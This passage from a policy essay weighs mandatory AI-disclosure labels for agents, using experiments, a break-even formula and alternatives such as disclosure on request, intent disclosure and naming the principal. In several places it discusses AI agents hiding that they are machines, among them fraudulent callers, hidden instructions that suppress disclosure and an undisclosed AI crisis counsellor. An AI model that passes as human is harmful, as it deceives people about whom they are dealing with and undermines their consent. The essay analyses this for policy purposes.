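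False reassurance is a more worrying problem, because it could make the worst agents more dangerous. If every honest agent announces that it is an AI, people may conclude that a caller who makes no announcement is human, which would help a fraudster who ignores the rule. No experiment has tested this with agents, but there is evidence from content labels. *EEG and Eye-Tracking Evidence That AI Disclosure Shapes Face Evaluation* (2026) describes the "implied truth effect": when only some items carry a credibility warning, people believe the unmarked ones more, even after researchers explain the labelling policy. *AI labeling reduces the perceived accuracy of online content* (2025) raises the same concern about text, since readers may assume unlabelled text is human-written and trust it more.

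Höltervennhoff, Ricker and colleagues (2025) ran the closest test, reported in *That's another doom I haven't thought about*. They showed 24 news posts, half with AI-made images and half with human-made ones, to 1,354 people in the EU and the United States. One group saw no labels, another saw an "AI-Generated" label on every AI-made image, and a third saw labels that were sometimes wrong. Participants correctly rejected false claims with AI-made images 84.9% of the time if the image had a label and 82.1% if it didn't. But the groups with labels were also about three percentage points more likely to believe false claims with human-made images, judging by the statistical model's coefficients. Overall, people who saw labels were slightly worse at telling true claims from false ones.

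These participants were judging whether a claim was true, which an AI label doesn't indicate. If agents had to be labeled, people would usually be right to conclude that anyone without a label was human. But without a label, most people may not suspect an AI anyway, as in Gallegos and colleagues' experiment, so the extra reassurance may be small. Its size would depend on how many agents broke the rule and whether people trusted the rule enough to draw that conclusion.

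Finally, people may ignore the labels. Gausen and colleagues point out that notices lose their effect as people get used to them, and that some chatbots display theirs in very small print. Even a useless label takes up attention that something else could use, so supporters of mandatory labels can't assume it does no harm. In Rauchfleisch and Jungherr's experiment, the label reduced the chatbot's influence only when it also described the chatbot's instructions. A company that has to show only the words "AI chatbot" will probably not describe those instructions too.

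### Behind the screen

Ishowo-Oloko and colleagues compare hidden bots to musicians at a blind audition. Major orchestras had candidates play behind a screen so that the jury couldn't see who they were, in particular whether they were women. This made hiring fairer and helped orchestras choose the best player. The argument is that if people accept not knowing whom they are hiring, they might also accept not knowing whether they are dealing with a machine, in return for better cooperation.

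The evidence that the screens worked is weaker than people usually assume. In *Orchestrating Impartiality* (1997), Goldin and Rouse estimated that blind auditions explained between 30% and 55% of the increase in women's share of new hires. In the published version, they acknowledge that some estimates have large standard errors and that one effect consistently goes the other way, but they think the evidence as a whole supports the screens. The Jakarta Post's *Can blind auditions help women succeed?* (2019) accepts a critic's complaint that the data may be too noisy to show an increase. It also reports Goldin's reply that her and Rouse's figure compares the same people in blind and non-blind auditions, and points to a similar result when reviewers of Hubble telescope proposals no longer saw who had written them.

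Even if the screens worked perfectly, the comparison with blind auditions has problems. The jury knows about the screen and has agreed to it, unlike someone who isn't told that a caller is an AI. The jury can also hear the music, so the screen hides only what is irrelevant to the job. Whether a caller is an AI is sometimes just as irrelevant, as with a restaurant booking, but it's highly relevant when the caller describes a personal tragedy. Discrimination can also harm a musician, whereas Ishowo-Oloko and colleagues themselves say that nobody owes a machine fairness. It can still harm a person whom an AI represents, so the comparison is strongest for AI delegates.

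A closer equivalent of the screen would be a channel where everyone knows that the other party may be a human or an AI, and nobody says which. This would deceive no one, and it could protect delegates from most of the penalty, since players in Dvorak and colleagues' study treated a partner who might be using ChatGPT much as they treated people. But people couldn't learn which kind of partner to trust, and testimony would be less credible because any story might be invented.

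### Permission to deceive

Ishowo-Oloko and colleagues think that only the people who deal with a machine can decide whether it may pass as human. But nobody can ask them at the time, because the question would reveal that they are dealing with a machine. People would have to agree to a general policy beforehand, without knowing when it would apply to them.

Shop workers may accept that some of their customers will be mystery shoppers, whom the company sends to test the service. They know who is responsible, the stakes are fairly low, and the company can tell them afterwards. A restaurant worker who answers a call from a stranger's agent has no such agreement with the stranger. Parliament could vote to allow undisclosed agents, but that wouldn't mean the worker had consented, and consent is supposed to protect individuals who would have said no.

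Who benefits also matters. In the repeated prisoner's dilemma, both players earn more if they cooperate, so a player might well accept being fooled into cooperating. In bargaining, an undisclosed AI gets more for the party it represents at the expense of the person it fools, who has no reason to accept the deception. Advance consent is therefore plausible only when the deceived person shares in the gain. Sellers can't be trusted to judge whether their customers benefit, because they have an incentive to claim that they do.

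One practical option is a register, like a do-not-call register, where people could say that they don't mind unlabelled agents. An agent would check the register before calling and identify itself to anyone not on it. Those who signed up would know that any caller might be an AI, so they would in effect have chosen not to be told.

### A break-even calculation

A simple calculation shows how the main costs and benefits trade off. Suppose that a share *q* of agents harm people by hiding what they are. Each does harm *h*, and disclosure would prevent a part *r* of it. The other agents are honest. Each honest dealing produces a gain *g*, added up over everyone it affects, and the label destroys a share *d* of that gain. A share *b* of the harmful agents and a share *c* of the honest ones obey the duty. The duty pays when

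*q · b · r · h* > (1 − *q*) *· c · d · g*

The left side is the harm that the duty prevents, and the right side is the honest gain that it destroys, both averaged over all agents. With the invented values *h* = €20, *r* = 0.5, *g* = €5, *d* = 0.1 and *c* = 1, a harmful agent that obeys the duty does €10 less harm, and an honest one does €0.50 less good.

If every harmful agent obeys (*b* = 1), the two sides are equal when 10*q* = 0.5(1 − *q*), or when *q* is about 5%. If only a fifth of them obey (*b* = 0.2), the left side falls to 2*q* and the threshold rises to 20%. Suppose 100 out of 1,000 agents are harmful. If all of them comply, the duty prevents €1,000 of harm and costs €450 in honest gains, which is a net benefit. If a fifth comply, it prevents only €200 of harm and still costs €450, which is a net loss.

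The next table changes one number at a time. Each percentage is the share of harmful agents above which a duty pays.

| Invented assumption | All harmful agents obey | A fifth obey |
|---|---|---|
| As above | 5% | 20% |
| The label destroys 2% of honest gains instead of 10% | 1% | 5% |
| Disclosure prevents a tenth of the harm instead of half | 20% | 56% |
| The harm is €500 instead of €20 | 0.2% | 1% |

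The case for a mandate depends heavily on the size of the harm, so an average over all agents isn't much use. A legislature would do better to make separate estimates for loans, dating and restaurant bookings. The numbers also depend on each other. If everyone already knows that a chatbot is an AI, a label prevents no harm and destroys no gain, so both *r* and *d* are close to zero. Compliance can also change. *Drowning in AI Slop* (2026) reports that people may engage less with content labelled as AI-made, which gives those who post it a reason not to disclose. If honest companies lose customers to rivals that break the rule, they may start to break it too.

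The formula leaves out false reassurance, but it's easy to add. If a fifth of harmful agents obey, the duty prevents an average of €2 of harm per harmful agent (0.2 × 0.5 × €20). The other four-fifths still do €20 of harm each. If the missing label makes people trust them more and raises that harm by 12.5%, the increase also averages €2 per harmful agent (0.8 × 0.125 × €20) and cancels the whole benefit. The duty then wouldn't be worth its cost, however many agents were harmful.

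The calculation also leaves out the value of a right to know, who bears the losses, and the cost of enforcement. It counts only the harm that labels do to honest dealings, although some job applicants and embarrassed customers prefer a machine. It also leaves out learning, which could make a duty to identify AI agents more valuable over time.

### Other rules

The table compares a label at the start of every interaction to five alternatives, which a legislature could also combine.

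| Rule | What it does for someone who doesn't suspect an AI | Likely cost to honest agents | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Label at the start | Informs them in time | Highest | Fraudsters ignore it |
| Disclosure on request | Nothing | Low, because few people ask | A hidden instruction can suppress it |
| Later disclosure | Informs them too late to refuse, but perhaps in time to cancel | Moderate | The harm may already have happened |
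| Intent disclosure | Shows what the agent is trying to achieve | Depends on the intent | Companies can lie about it |
| Naming the principal | Shows who is responsible | Perhaps lower than with a bare label | Privacy, and prejudice against the person named |
| Label for high stakes only | Informs them where it matters most | Limited to those settings | The boundary is hard to draw |

Disclosure on request lets people enjoy a role-play or get a quick answer and still find out whether they're talking to an AI when they want to know. It also works on the phone, where there's no screen for a notice. Gausen and colleagues considered a fixed phrase, such as "AI alert", that would always trigger disclosure. They rejected it partly because attackers would know which words to train a model to ignore. They also admit that disclosure on request doesn't help people who never think to ask, such as parents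 who hear a cloned voice of their child in a fake kidnapping. Those people need protection most, so disclosure on request works better alongside a label than in place of one. Stanford HAI also points out that human callers might pretend to be bots to escape blame.

Dignum suggests that people should be able to find out afterwards whether they were dealing with an AI, which would preserve accountability and most of the learning. This makes sense for small matters. For a loan, it would help only if the customer could still cancel, so a legislature could add a cooling-off period that starts when the customer learns that the caller was an AI. But if late disclosure became common, people would start to suspect every caller, and honest agents would lose much of what they had gained by waiting to disclose.

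Intent disclosure has the best experimental support, from the persuasive chatbot and Erlei's markets, but it goes too far if it exposes everything. An agent buying a used car can't reveal that its principal will pay up to €9,000 without undermining the principal's bargaining position. A workable rule would make the agent disclose which side it is on and what it has been told to achieve, but not its negotiating limits. Regulators would need access to the real instructions, since otherwise a company could publish more attractive ones.

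The argument for naming the principal, the party an agent acts for, is much older than AI. *AI Agents and the Law* (Riedl and Desai, 2025) explains the rule for human agents. If the agent discloses the principal and has the authority to make the deal, the contract binds the principal. If the agent doesn't disclose the principal, the other side can sue the agent, which gives the agent a good reason to disclose. Nobody can sue software for payment, so that incentive disappears. The paper gives the example of bots that book restaurant tables and resell the reservations. If nobody turns up, the restaurant has no one to pursue except perhaps the bot's developer. The restaurant may want to refuse such bots but still accept an agent that represents a regular customer, and the label "AI" doesn't help it tell them apart.

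Von Schenk and colleagues' experiment suggests that naming the principal may also disadvantage that person less than the AI label alone, because it makes clear that a human will get the money. But a name can reveal someone's sex or ethnic background, the kind of information the orchestras' screens were meant to hide. *Who is the 'I' in AI?* (2026) describes a way to avoid this, in which an agent proves only the details that a particular transaction requires. A restaurant could confirm that a booking is for a real customer with a valid card, and get the name only if the customer doesn't turn up.

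Organisations can require agents to be registered without a new law. *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) proposes that they refuse unregistered agents, just as they refuse customers whose identity they can't verify. Each organisation that does so puts pressure on others to register their agents, and registration also gives customers a record of what an agent did in their name. A bank could refuse unregistered agents fairly easily, but someone who answers the phone at home couldn't. Arbel and colleagues doubt that naming a human is enough in any case, because agents increasingly make decisions that no human reviews. They propose a new kind of company that people could sue directly, owned by identifiable humans and run by AIs.

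The last option is to require labels only where the stakes are high. The ethicist Brent Mittelstadt, quoted in *Human bias burdens bots* (el-Showk, 2019), hopes people will have a right to know they are dealing with an AI in most situations, or at least wherever the interaction could cause material or psychological harm. In the same article, Talal Rahwan, who led the 2019 experiment, says that a blanket policy may not be best for every objective. The break-even calculation also supports limiting labels to high-stakes cases, because when each harmful agent can do great damage, a label is justified even if few agents are harmful.

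A narrower rule would also avoid some objections to a general one. In MIT Sloan Management Review's *Artificial Intelligence Disclosures Are Key to Customer Trust*, Douglas Hamilton of Nasdaq argues that no good definition separates AI from other software. In the same article, MIT's Sanjay Sarma is reluctant to support a mandate that doesn't list the harms it is meant to prevent. According to ScienceAlert's *Do you have a right to know*, EFF objected that labelling every social media bot would restrict the speech of people who use bots for poetry or satire, but accepted labels for election bots.

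However, high stakes are hard to recognise in advance, since a romance scam, for example, begins with small talk. High stakes also don't always favour disclosure. Stanford HAI asks whether an AI crisis counsellor might be right not to disclose that it is an AI if its help depends on seeming human. People seem to take less comfort from a message once they know that an AI wrote it. But a person in crisis may find it especially hard to cope with learning the truth halfway through a conversation, and never agreed to that risk. The case for an exception is weak until someone shows that an AI counsellor is worse at keeping people safe when it discloses what it is.

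Any of these rules could come with an expiry date, so that legislators would have to look at the evidence again. Parliament withdrew the red flag rule in 1896, and Walsh accepts that society may repeal an AI version once such systems are normal. Walsh adds that if driverless cars turn out to drive better than people, it might make more sense to mark the cars that humans drive.
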